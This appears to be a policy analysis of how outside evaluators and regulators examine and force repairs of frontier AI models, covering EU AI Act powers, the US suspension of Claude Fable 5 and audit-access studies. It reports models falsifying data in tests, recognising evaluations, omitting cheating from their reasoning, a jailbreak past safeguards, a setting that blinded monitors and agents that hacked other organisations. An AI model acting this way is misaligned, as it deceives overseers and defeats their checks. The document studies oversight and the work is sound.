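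Apollo's test of GPT‑6 Astra shows how much the chain of thought can change a conclusion. Apollo had three days with a near-final version and could read its chain of thought on two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT‑5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Judged by outputs alone, that is about a 200-fold improvement. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum. Given this awareness and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. Apollo couldn't tell whether Sol had been equally suspicious, because it had no access to Sol's chain of thought.

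*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which a third-party evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The decision was honest, but it left the developer without an outside check.

### How readable is GPT‑6 Astra's reasoning?

The chain of thought only helps if it shows what the model is doing. OpenAI reports that GPT‑6 Astra's chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour than GPT‑5.6 Sol's, mostly because it is shorter and sometimes empty. When Astra reasons at greater length, most of the gap disappears. OpenAI is still investigating the cause of the decline, but is fairly confident that it was not any significant direct grading of the chain of thought.

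AISI tested some of the abilities that a model would need to hide its reasoning.

| AISI's measurement | GPT‑5.6 Sol | GPT‑6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon on competition mathematics without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Samples in which the model controlled its chain of thought as instructed | 48% | 93% |

Astra can therefore solve much harder problems without writing anything for an evaluator to read. AISI could generally understand the raw reasoning Astra did write, although it was compressed and contained more phrases with no clear meaning than before. Preliminary evidence suggested that the reasoning became harder to read later in long tasks.

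Most outsiders see only a summary of a model's reasoning. On long simulated hacking tasks, up to 80% of these summaries were missing from the service AISI used.

AISI had little time and did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors. It also warns that the mathematics result may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. But models don't need unusual abilities to leave something out of their chains of thought. In a separate AISI study, models that cheated often didn't mention it there, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accepts that auditors will need methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

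### Taking the developer's word for it

Outsiders who find a fault often have to rely on the developer's word that it is fixed. After the METR and Redwood pilot, OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. CNA reports that the evaluators said they had not verified the fixes.

This isn't evidence that the patches failed, and OpenAI had good reason to repair a system that monitors its own agents. But a patch can block the route an evaluator described and leave a similar one open. The evaluators who found the first route are well placed to look for others, but OpenAI would have to give them access again. OpenAI was also expanding the monitoring system during the pilot, and the pilot did not cover the additions, so a follow-up evaluation would have to examine those as well as the patches.

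Faults in public products are easier to recheck. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. Because CAISI had attacked the released product, it could repeat the attack after a fix without asking for access to OpenAI's internal systems.

Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to be continuous, partly so that evaluators can test whether corrective measures keep working. They also want developers to publish which of the evaluators' recommendations they will adopt and to report on their progress.

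### What an outside body would need to certify a repair

| Requirement | What outsiders get today |
|---|---|
| The model before and after the repair | Usually a single pre-release version; METR and Apollo are due to get some checkpoints at OpenAI |
| Tests that the developer hasn't used | AISI and Apollo can write their own |
| Records of what went into the repair | Apollo is due to get training data and records of interventions at OpenAI, which can withhold some material |
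| The raw chain of thought, and proof that training didn't grade it | AISI and Apollo have read it for some models, but have usually had to trust the developer about the grading |
| Internal activity, and a way to suppress test awareness | Goodfire is due to get access to OpenAI's internal models; Apollo is asking for evaluators to have both as standard |
| Proof that customers have the repaired version, and records of how it behaves | Very little; Anthropic's agreement with METR makes an exception for customer data |
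| Enough time, and a right to return | Three days for Apollo's test of GPT‑6 Astra, and four months for its embedded assessment |

AISI could already certify that a particular jailbreak no longer works on the version it has, by running the attack before and after the fix and reading the answers. Certifying that a model has stopped deceiving people would be much harder, because AISI would have to rule out that the model had recognised the test. No announced agreement gives AISI the training records or the means to suppress that recognition. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI comes closer, but it is temporary and covers only selected models.

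## Ordering a correction that the developer must carry out

AISI can only examine what developers agree to show it. The European Commission has a legal right to demand access to a model, and in June 2026 the US government got one switched off in an evening. Both still have to rely on the developer to repair the model.

### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models and adds duties for the most powerful ones, which it calls models with systemic risk. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. Its main powers are in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*, which the Commission publishes online.

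| Article | What the Commission can do | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Answer by the deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with its own staff or independent experts | Give access through an API or other technical means, including source code |
| 93 | Request measures to comply with the Act or reduce a risk, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Make the change, or take the model off the market |
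| 101 | Impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Pay |

Before the Commission can evaluate a model, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission also needs a reason, which can be that the developer's answers under Article 91 were insufficient or that the model may pose a systemic risk across the EU. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by raising an alert.

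Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model has no such condition, although any request must be necessary and appropriate. As written, the article may therefore require less technical evidence for taking a model off the market than for repairing it.

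The developer can also propose the correction. If it offers commitments during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. The Commission then doesn't need to design a technical remedy, but it still has to judge whether the developer's plan will work.

Although Article 93 uses the word "requests", a developer that ignores one risks a fine, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Developers can also be fined for refusing access or giving misleading information. The maximum fine is €15 million, or 3% of turnover for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

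### The access an evaluator could get

The Act is vague about what "access" means. The Commission set out the details on July 20, 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Under the regulation, the Commission can ask for the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It can ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, so the developer can't learn the tests and train the model to pass them.

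These terms are much stronger than those OpenAI has agreed with Apollo or METR. Changing the system's state would probably include suppressing the model's awareness that it is being tested. The regulation doesn't list training data, reward models or checkpoints, but some employees have access to those, so the Commission has a good argument that it can demand them. But the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a developer could argue that the Commission doesn't need its entire training recipe to investigate one fault.

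None of this gives the Commission the right to retrain the model and put the result into service. An evaluation could conceivably include an experiment on a copy, if the Commission argued that it needed the experiment to confirm a cause. But the developer would have to make any lasting change.

The Commission also needs people who can use this access. In 2025 it offered about €9 million in contracts for outside technical help testing models for dangers such as hacking and loss of control. That is far less than AISI's £360 million in funding, though the AI Office also has its own technical staff.

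The Commission can also appoint independent experts. When judging their independence, the regulation requires it to consider any contracts they have had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo, which have some of the most relevant experience, have just signed agreements with the companies they would be evaluating. The rule doesn't automatically exclude them, but each agreement that gives evaluators experience inside a company also makes them look less independent to the Commission.

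In an emergency, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence supports this at first sight.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice offers a softer route to outside testing. Most of the relevant developers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Signatories agree to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version of a model, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They are exempt if they show that the model is at least as safe as one that has already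 passed an assessment. The developer publishes the criteria for choosing the evaluators and applies them itself.

### What the AI Office has used so far

The AI Office's publicly reported enforcement has so far consisted of requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first to August 24, 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, but that was a Saturday, so the earlier date is more likely.

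One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data, and covered how they complied with copyright law. The other covered model security, independent evaluation, and how developers monitor models after release. The answers would help anyone investigating a fault, but a developer can provide all of them without giving the AI Office access to the model.

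The Commission did not publicly name the companies that received the security questions. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, and that the questions concerned the attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins by Anthropic's models at three other organisations. Both companies had briefed the Commission before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But the AI Office judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

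The formal questions went out more than a month after OpenAI disclosed, on July 21, that it was responsible for the attack. Part of that delay was legal, because the enforcement powers began only on August 2. The answers may also lead to an argument about jurisdiction. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never on sale in Europe or anywhere else, so the Commission had nothing to withdraw or recall.

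### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The US government has no comparable set of powers over AI models, yet it stopped one much faster. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking.

Amazon researchers then found a way around some of those safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The researchers' report reached the government.

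| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 12 | At 5:21 pm Eastern Time, Anthropic receives a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from both models. By midnight it has switched them off for everyone |
| June 26 | Commerce lets selected organisations, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, use Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the restrictions on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

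The R Street Institute, an American think tank, is the source for the midnight deadline in the table. The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so the order led to a worldwide shutdown in less than seven hours.

The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, says that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents this account alongside Anthropic's. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company said that officials gave no details in their first call and asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source denied that Anthropic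 had refused to fix anything. Officials did not tell Anthropic how to repair the safeguards in either account.

They also disagree about whether the fault was serious. A senior official told Fox Business that the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later tested the examples in Amazon's report on other models, and all of them could write the same demonstration of an exploit, including weaker ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

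Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play down the problem, but checking whether a much weaker model could do the same thing was a sensible test. If it can, blocking it in Fable 5 does little to stop an attacker. The test doesn't rule out that someone could have used a similar technique to get something more dangerous out of Fable 5.

### The authority behind the order

The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally govern the sale of items such as advanced chips to other countries. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can privately notify a company that it now needs a licence to export something, using an "is informed" letter that takes effect at once. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order to Anthropic and hadn't needed to.

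The legal difficulty is that nobody had exported the model. Its weights stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled, while users sent prompts and received answers. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". But *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, argues that answering a prompt releases very little, because the user never sees the weights or the source code. The bureau had previously classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

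The government's best reply is to point to distillation, in which someone copies part of a model's ability by training a new model on a huge number of its answers. The essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, which is also possible but laborious, and which the rules on deemed exports exempt. The provision cited in the letter was also a poor fit, because it concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, while the order covered foreigners from all countries.

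Rozenshtein finds the legal framework at least plausible but doubts that remote use of a model counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it. By the time a company sued over the order on June 23, Anthropic had kept both models off for eleven days, so doubts about the government's authority had not slowed the shutdown.

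### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic responded by training a new safety classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, an older model.

Anthropic worked closely with the government on the repair. Researchers at CAISI, a government body, tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that they found them extraordinarily strong. CAISI made a real technical contribution by testing the repair, but Anthropic built it.

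The classifier is also a limited repair. It filters what reaches users but leaves the underlying model's hacking ability intact, which Anthropic wanted to keep for its partners anyway. It makes more mistakes on harmless requests during ordinary programming. A 99% success rate also gives less protection against someone who can keep trying. If 1% of attempts got through independently, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success ($1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$). Anthropic adds that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might detect someone making 100 attempts.

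The order may have hindered the repair. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models, and Rozenshtein warned at the time that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter that let those employees use Mythos 5 again, two weeks after the shutdown. A regulator that wants a fault fixed quickly should exempt the people working on the repair from such an order.

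### What ended the suspension

Anthropic offered more than the new classifier. In his June 30 letter lifting the restrictions, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the company's promises to address security risks in the two models and to work with the government on standards for future ones (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). Anthropic also agreed to report malicious activity involving either model. The department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

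Anthropic also publicly committed to give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to work with the testers, and provide computing power for their research. The government had obtained some of the access it lacked by using its power to stop a model. If it uses this access, its next order could be better informed.

The two sides had no agreed way to decide how bad a jailbreak has to be before a government should step in. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. Anthropic would benefit from such a standard and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft,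 Google and others, so governments would be wise to test the scores themselves.

The case also affected OpenAI, which had received no such letter. In late June, it limited the release of GPT‑5.6 Sol at the government's request, offering a preview only to partners that the administration had approved. Kessler made the voluntary process for sharing models before release less voluntary when he told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow it.

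### State laws, federal bills and a voluntary accord

Other American measures focus on disclosure and audits. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. Violations carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million each. The state can learn about a fault from these disclosures, but the law doesn't provide for ordering the developer to change the model. Illinois's SB 315 deals with audits, which also leave the repair to the developer.

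The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that disliked an auditor's findings could ignore them, though doing so would do some harm to its reputation.

Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the standards and the procedure if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off. On July 23, members of Congress introduced two bills on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Either bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

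### When a regulator names the repair

Regulators have sometimes been much more specific than the Commerce Department was. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The Garante then published a list of changes it required before it would lift the order. They included a check on users' ages, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and a way to have false information about themselves corrected or erased.

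OpenAI restored the service on April 28, about four weeks after blocking it. It had added an age check to the sign-up process and a form for objecting to training. The Garante could describe these changes to the product precisely without knowing how ChatGPT worked inside. It also asked OpenAI to correct false statements, which meant changing what the model had learned. OpenAI said this was technically impossible at the time and offered to erase the information instead. The Garante had to accept OpenAI's account of what could be done, and it let the service resume.

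In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete the facial recognition models it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. The order was clear and easy to write because deleting a model doesn't require anyone to understand it. Such an order wouldn't help a regulator that wants the fault fixed and the model kept in use.

The EU's rules might eventually allow a more precise order. If the Commission had the same access as the developer's employees, it could find out for itself whether user ratings had made a chatbot flatter people. If it could show that the flattery amounted to a systemic risk, it could then request under Article 93 that the developer remove those ratings from the reward. If the developer reported that the change had made the model worse at something important, the Commission would need evaluators who could check whether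 that was true.

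## How much of the gap is technical and how much is access policy

The European Commission can demand the same access as OpenAI's own staff, but it may not have enough people who know how to use it. AISI has such people but often lacks the access. To tell these problems apart, suppose a developer gave one of its tools to a capable outside body, such as AISI or METR. The body might be able to use the tool at once, or it might first have to hire staff, find computing power or improve its security. It might also fail because nobody, including the developer, has a reliable method.

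### Tool by tool

| Tool | If granted tomorrow | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and transcripts | Usable at once | Three outsiders reconstructed most of the Hugging Face attack in six days |
| Evaluation suites, for faults a model doesn't hide | Usable at once | AISI and Apollo already write their own |
| Evaluation suites, for faults a model may hide | No reliable method | GPT‑6 Astra suspected a test so often that Apollo could conclude little from its good results |
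| Versions without safeguards | Usable at once, in a secure test environment | AISI already tests models with their filters off, and its July accident showed why security matters |
| Checkpoints | Usable at once | Testing an old version works like testing a new one |
| Training data | Usable at once | All three teams that had the data and weights found the planted fault in the 2025 auditing game |
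| Reward models and training environments | Usable at once for scoring answers; repairing them takes specialists | The nonprofit behind Olmo 3 runs its own, but for a narrower range of tasks |
| Weights, to run and retrain a copy | After improving security and finding chips | Perplexity retrained R1, but those weights were public and needed no guarding |
| Internal activity, to look for a cause | After building tools for that model | Goodfire built sparse autoencoders for R1 |
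| Internal activity, to prove that a model is honest | No reliable method | Goyal and colleagues found that lie detectors did much worse on new kinds of lie |
| Training recipe | After hiring experienced engineers | Olmo 3's developers had to search for new settings with each base model |
| Training compute | After buying or borrowing chips | Repeating a frontier model's final post-training runs might take Britain's Isambard-AI 74 days |
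| Control of the live service | After hiring people to run it | Restoring the old GPT‑4o took OpenAI's own engineers about 24 hours |

For finding a fault and tracing its cause, the gap between developers and outsiders is mainly a matter of access, because an outside body could use most of the tools immediately if it had access. Most of the tools for changing a model require preparation. Where nobody, including the developer, has a reliable method, better access would only let outsiders help look for one.

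Some of today's shortage of skills comes from earlier decisions to withhold access. A government is unlikely to hire engineers to work on reward models it may never receive, and engineers who don't work for the developers can't practise on them.

Access is of little use without preparation. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared seven sets of American security rules, including those for the nuclear and chemical industries. Companies followed the rules less consistently when the body in charge lacked authority, money or expertise. The comparison concerned security, not the correction of models, but the Commission could easily have the same problem.

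Outsiders also have no good way to check that a developer has given them everything. The Hugging Face investigators faced this problem, since all their data came from OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice. The second, their near-term goal for the leading companies, relies less on what the company says about itself. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

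### Three levels of access

In the same month, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for evaluators who test models for dangerous capabilities.

| Level | Access to the model | Information and time | What it would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts and answers, chain of thought, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, filters on or off | System prompt, list of safeguards, topics left out of training; at least 20 working days | Detection of obvious faults |
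| 2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, the filters' verdicts | The developer's evaluation methods and the deployed model's settings; at least 20 working days | More precise measurements and harder tests of the safeguards |
| 3 | All internal activity and the ability to change it, fine-tuning with the evaluator's own loss function, direct tests of the filters | Breakdown of the training data, full internal evaluation reports; more than 20 working days | Detection of faults that the answers alone don't reveal |

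Each level includes everything in the one before. Charnock and colleagues link the levels to the EU's Code of Practice, under which evaluators should have "appropriate" access, though the Code doesn't define exactly what that means.

The second level would help, for example, by letting evaluators see word probabilities. If a model begins its answer to a dangerous request with "Sure" 1% of the time, an evaluator who can only read answers needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing this once ($1-0.99^{300}\approx 0.95$). An evaluator who can see word probabilities can read the 1% from a single attempt.

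Charnock and colleagues consider the second level "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. OpenAI has previously let outsiders fine-tune models and see word probabilities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI details of their filters. If an evaluator lacks this access today, the developer probably decided against it. Giving evaluators more time requires even less technology. The Code considers 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations, but evaluators had one week for Claude Sonnet 4 and one week for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers have a reason to keep evaluations short, since a long one can delay a release and the model may change while evaluators are still working on it.

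The third level is more experimental. Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model, although Goodfire's November agreement with OpenAI may change that. Even this level doesn't include reward models, training environments or the compute to repeat a training run. An evaluator could test a repair on a copy of the model, but couldn't retrain it with one reward signal removed.

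### Three simulated audits

Auditors usually ask for deeper access, and companies usually resist. Goyal and colleagues measured how much difference deeper access makes, and whether more data or computing power could make up for the lack of it. They simulated three kinds of audit, each using a small neural network called a probe in place of the auditor.

| Question for the auditor | Models audited | Data | Size of probe |
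|---|---|---|---|
| How differently does the model treat two groups of people? | 1,650 small classifiers | 4–100 queries | 500–200,000 parameters |
| Did the developer report the model's real answer? | 1,500 small classifiers | 1–1,400 queries | 500–100,000 parameters |
| Is this reply a lie? | Four language models with 24–72 billion weights | 100–3,000 transcripts | About 1,200–30,000 parameters |

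The researchers increased access in steps. The probe first received only the model's answer, then the score or probabilities behind it, and then the activity in its hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its calculation), starting with the layer nearest the output. For each combination of access $\ell$, data $n$ and probe size $p$, they recorded the best result they could get, $P(\ell,n,p)$. If two combinations satisfy

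$$P(\ell_1,n_1,p)=P(\ell_2,n_2,p),\qquad \ell_1>\ell_2,\quad n_1<n_2$$

then an auditor with less access can reach the same result by collecting more data.

In the fairness audit, deeper access reduced the error in the estimated difference between the groups by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and with reasonably large probes, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. This makes sense because the auditor is comparing two averages of the model's answers, which are visible without deeper access. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, so going from 4 to 100 queries would cut it to a fifth.

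The manipulation audit gave the opposite result. The simulated developer sometimes answered a query with the model's real response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. Goyal and colleagues measured how often the probes rated a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Probes given only the answers scored about 0.5, however much data or compute they had. Adding access to the score behind each answer raised this by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, and the first hidden layer by another 0.05. So an auditor who fears that a developer is doctoring its evidence can't make up for missing access by asking more questions.

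### Detecting lies

The third audit, the most relevant to frontier models, used a public collection of transcripts in which users ask a model whether a statement is true. The model has a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. A reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

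Access to one hidden layer raised the probes' score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. A company that refuses to show an auditor its model's internal activity could therefore partly compensate by providing many more transcripts. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger never added more than 0.035.

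How well extra data could replace access to a model's layers varied between models. Probes given only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral. For the Mistral model, extra data could fully make up for the lack of access to its layers. A rule that sets the necessary access by testing one model may therefore be wrong for another.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't trained on, such as pretending not to know something when a user says they want to cause harm. With all the data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one new kind of lie, the probes did no better than guessing for two of the models. More training data tended to make results on new kinds of lie slightly worse, and more access did the same for some kinds. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise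 the effects of an instruction to lie, whereas a developer trying to correct a deceptive model is mostly worried about lies the model tells without being instructed to.

### What carries over to frontier models

The numbers in the first two audits probably don't carry over to frontier models, because those classifiers had only five inputs and a few dozen artificial neurons. The language models are more realistic, but the largest has about a ninth as many weights as DeepSeek's R1. The results are also somewhat optimistic, because the exchange rates come from the best of 64 runs. The researchers could pick that run because they knew the right answers, which a real auditor usually doesn't know.

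Goyal and colleagues use "compute" to mean the size of the probe, and even their largest probe is tiny. Retraining a model takes vastly more computing power, so the small benefit from a bigger probe doesn't mean that outsiders need little of it to correct a model. The study also didn't vary access to weights or training data, which matter most for tracing a cause.

The broader finding, that how much access an auditor needs depends on the question, is more likely to hold. Charnock and colleagues reach a similar view through a different argument. They doubt that one kind of access can replace another, because an evaluator limited to prompts would struggle to find some hidden faults even with the whole training data set. But they also think deeper access can partly make up for a short evaluation, since word probabilities give precise results from fewer attempts.

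### Trade secrets and stolen weights

An evaluator can learn a lot about how a company builds its models. A model's word probabilities alone can reveal parts of its architecture, and someone who works with several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. But a developer's own engineers know far more, and many can leave for a competitor. In their September paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues suggest making evaluators wait before they join a rival. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait one year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

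Developers can protect documents well by having evaluators work on site. In patent lawsuits, experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer and can't take copies away. Companies planning a merger put sensitive information in a "clean room", where they log every visit and let nothing out. Evaluators can still remember what they read, so a developer has some reason to limit who sees its full training recipe.

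*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise in which an employee who reports to the company's board leads the audit and brings in outside specialists, each with limited access. This reduces the risk of leaks, but the audit is less independent than one from an outside firm and might reassure the board much more than the public.

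Stolen weights are more dangerous than stolen documents because a thief could remove the model's safeguards and nobody could recall the copy. Sending weights to an evaluator gives thieves another place to attack, which is a good reason to keep the weights on the developer's servers. Evaluators can still work with them there, either on site or through an interface that lets them examine the model without downloading it.

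Another method keeps the model's weights secret from the evaluator and the test questions secret from the developer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) used a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even its owner can't read it. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, which the developer and the evaluator each check against the software they agreed on. The developer then uploads the weights and the evaluator uploads the test questions, both through encrypted connections. The enclave runs the test, sends back the overall scores and shuts down.

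The team tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in this way with private questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Singapore's AI safety institute also tested it with its own prompts about harmful content. An earlier trial with AISI and Anthropic had used only GPT‑2, a very old model, and five rows of data.

A cloud company could defeat this method's protection by colluding with the chip maker. Google owned both the model and the cloud service, so the evaluators had to trust that the chip makers wouldn't help it do so. Flash Lite is also a much lighter model than Google's best, and someone tracing a fault needs to read individual answers, not only overall scores. Enclaves are already useful for keeping tests secret from developers, but it will probably take more work before outsiders can use them to investigate a frontier model.

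### Privacy, national security and staff time

Logs can contain customers' medical questions and business plans, so a developer shouldn't simply hand them to a stranger. Some investigations don't need customers' data. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were in a research run with no customers. For a fault like flattery, where customers' conversations are the best evidence, developers could copy the arrangement used for health records, where researchers analyse the data inside a controlled system and staff check what they want to take out. Trask and colleagues mention MedPerf, a platform that tests medical AI on hospitals' data without the data leaving the hospital. A test for flattery could similarly run inside OpenAI and send out only the counts. This works well for measuring a fault, but someone will have to read some of the conversations to understand it.

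The national security concern is that a hostile state could learn how to get hacking help from a model or how to get past its safeguards. This is a better argument for choosing evaluators carefully than for having none. International nuclear inspectors visit facilities in countries that deeply distrust one another. The host country must approve each inspector, can have them escorted, and limits them to agreed locations.

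Secrecy can also hinder testing. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that at a meeting in August, the Trump administration told a few companies it would not publish its framework for voluntary government reviews. People in the industry worried that other companies might not volunteer because they knew too little about what they would be agreeing to.

Hosting evaluators also takes time from engineers, lawyers and security staff. Companies already do much of this work for any new employee, and standard contracts and a dedicated contact person would reduce the rest. The benefits can be large. In its short pilot at Anthropic, METR found, among other flaws, that changing a single setting made Anthropic's system mislabel its own agents' activity, so monitors were much less likely to check it. METR said this would be "highly non-obvious" to someone without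 specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. For comparison, OpenAI has said the Hugging Face incident caused great cost and delays to its research.

Staff time is a bigger problem for the evaluators. Few organisations can do this work, and a team inside one company can't test another company's model at the same time.

### The dispute over publication

Developers that agree to give evaluators access may still disagree with them about what evaluators can publish. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, on October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication.

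Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve full reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

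Redaction is hard to limit because the same fact can be a trade secret and the cause of a fault. If a chatbot flatters people because of how its reward signals are balanced, the developer will want to keep that balance confidential, but an evaluator can't fully explain the flattery without it. The best answer is to keep redactions narrow and let evaluators say whether the redacted material affects their conclusions, as Apollo can at OpenAI.

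A developer may also want to hide something merely because it is embarrassing or could help someone sue. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers will largely have to accept the risk of exposure, since the purpose of an assessment is to find such things. They also see voluntary assessments as unfair because they expose only the companies that take part. This is a reason to make assessments compulsory.

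Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in September, in a letter that more than 200 researchers signed. The letter calls for evaluators to have control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The Hugging Face investigators had a similar worry when they drafted their report.

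### Will the gap widen or narrow?

*Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, argues that outsiders are likely to fall further behind. It predicts that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. Developers may also keep some models to themselves, filter the public versions but not the ones their own staff use, or charge more than outsiders can afford. The post also predicts that governments will add to the delay by making powerful models harder to release.

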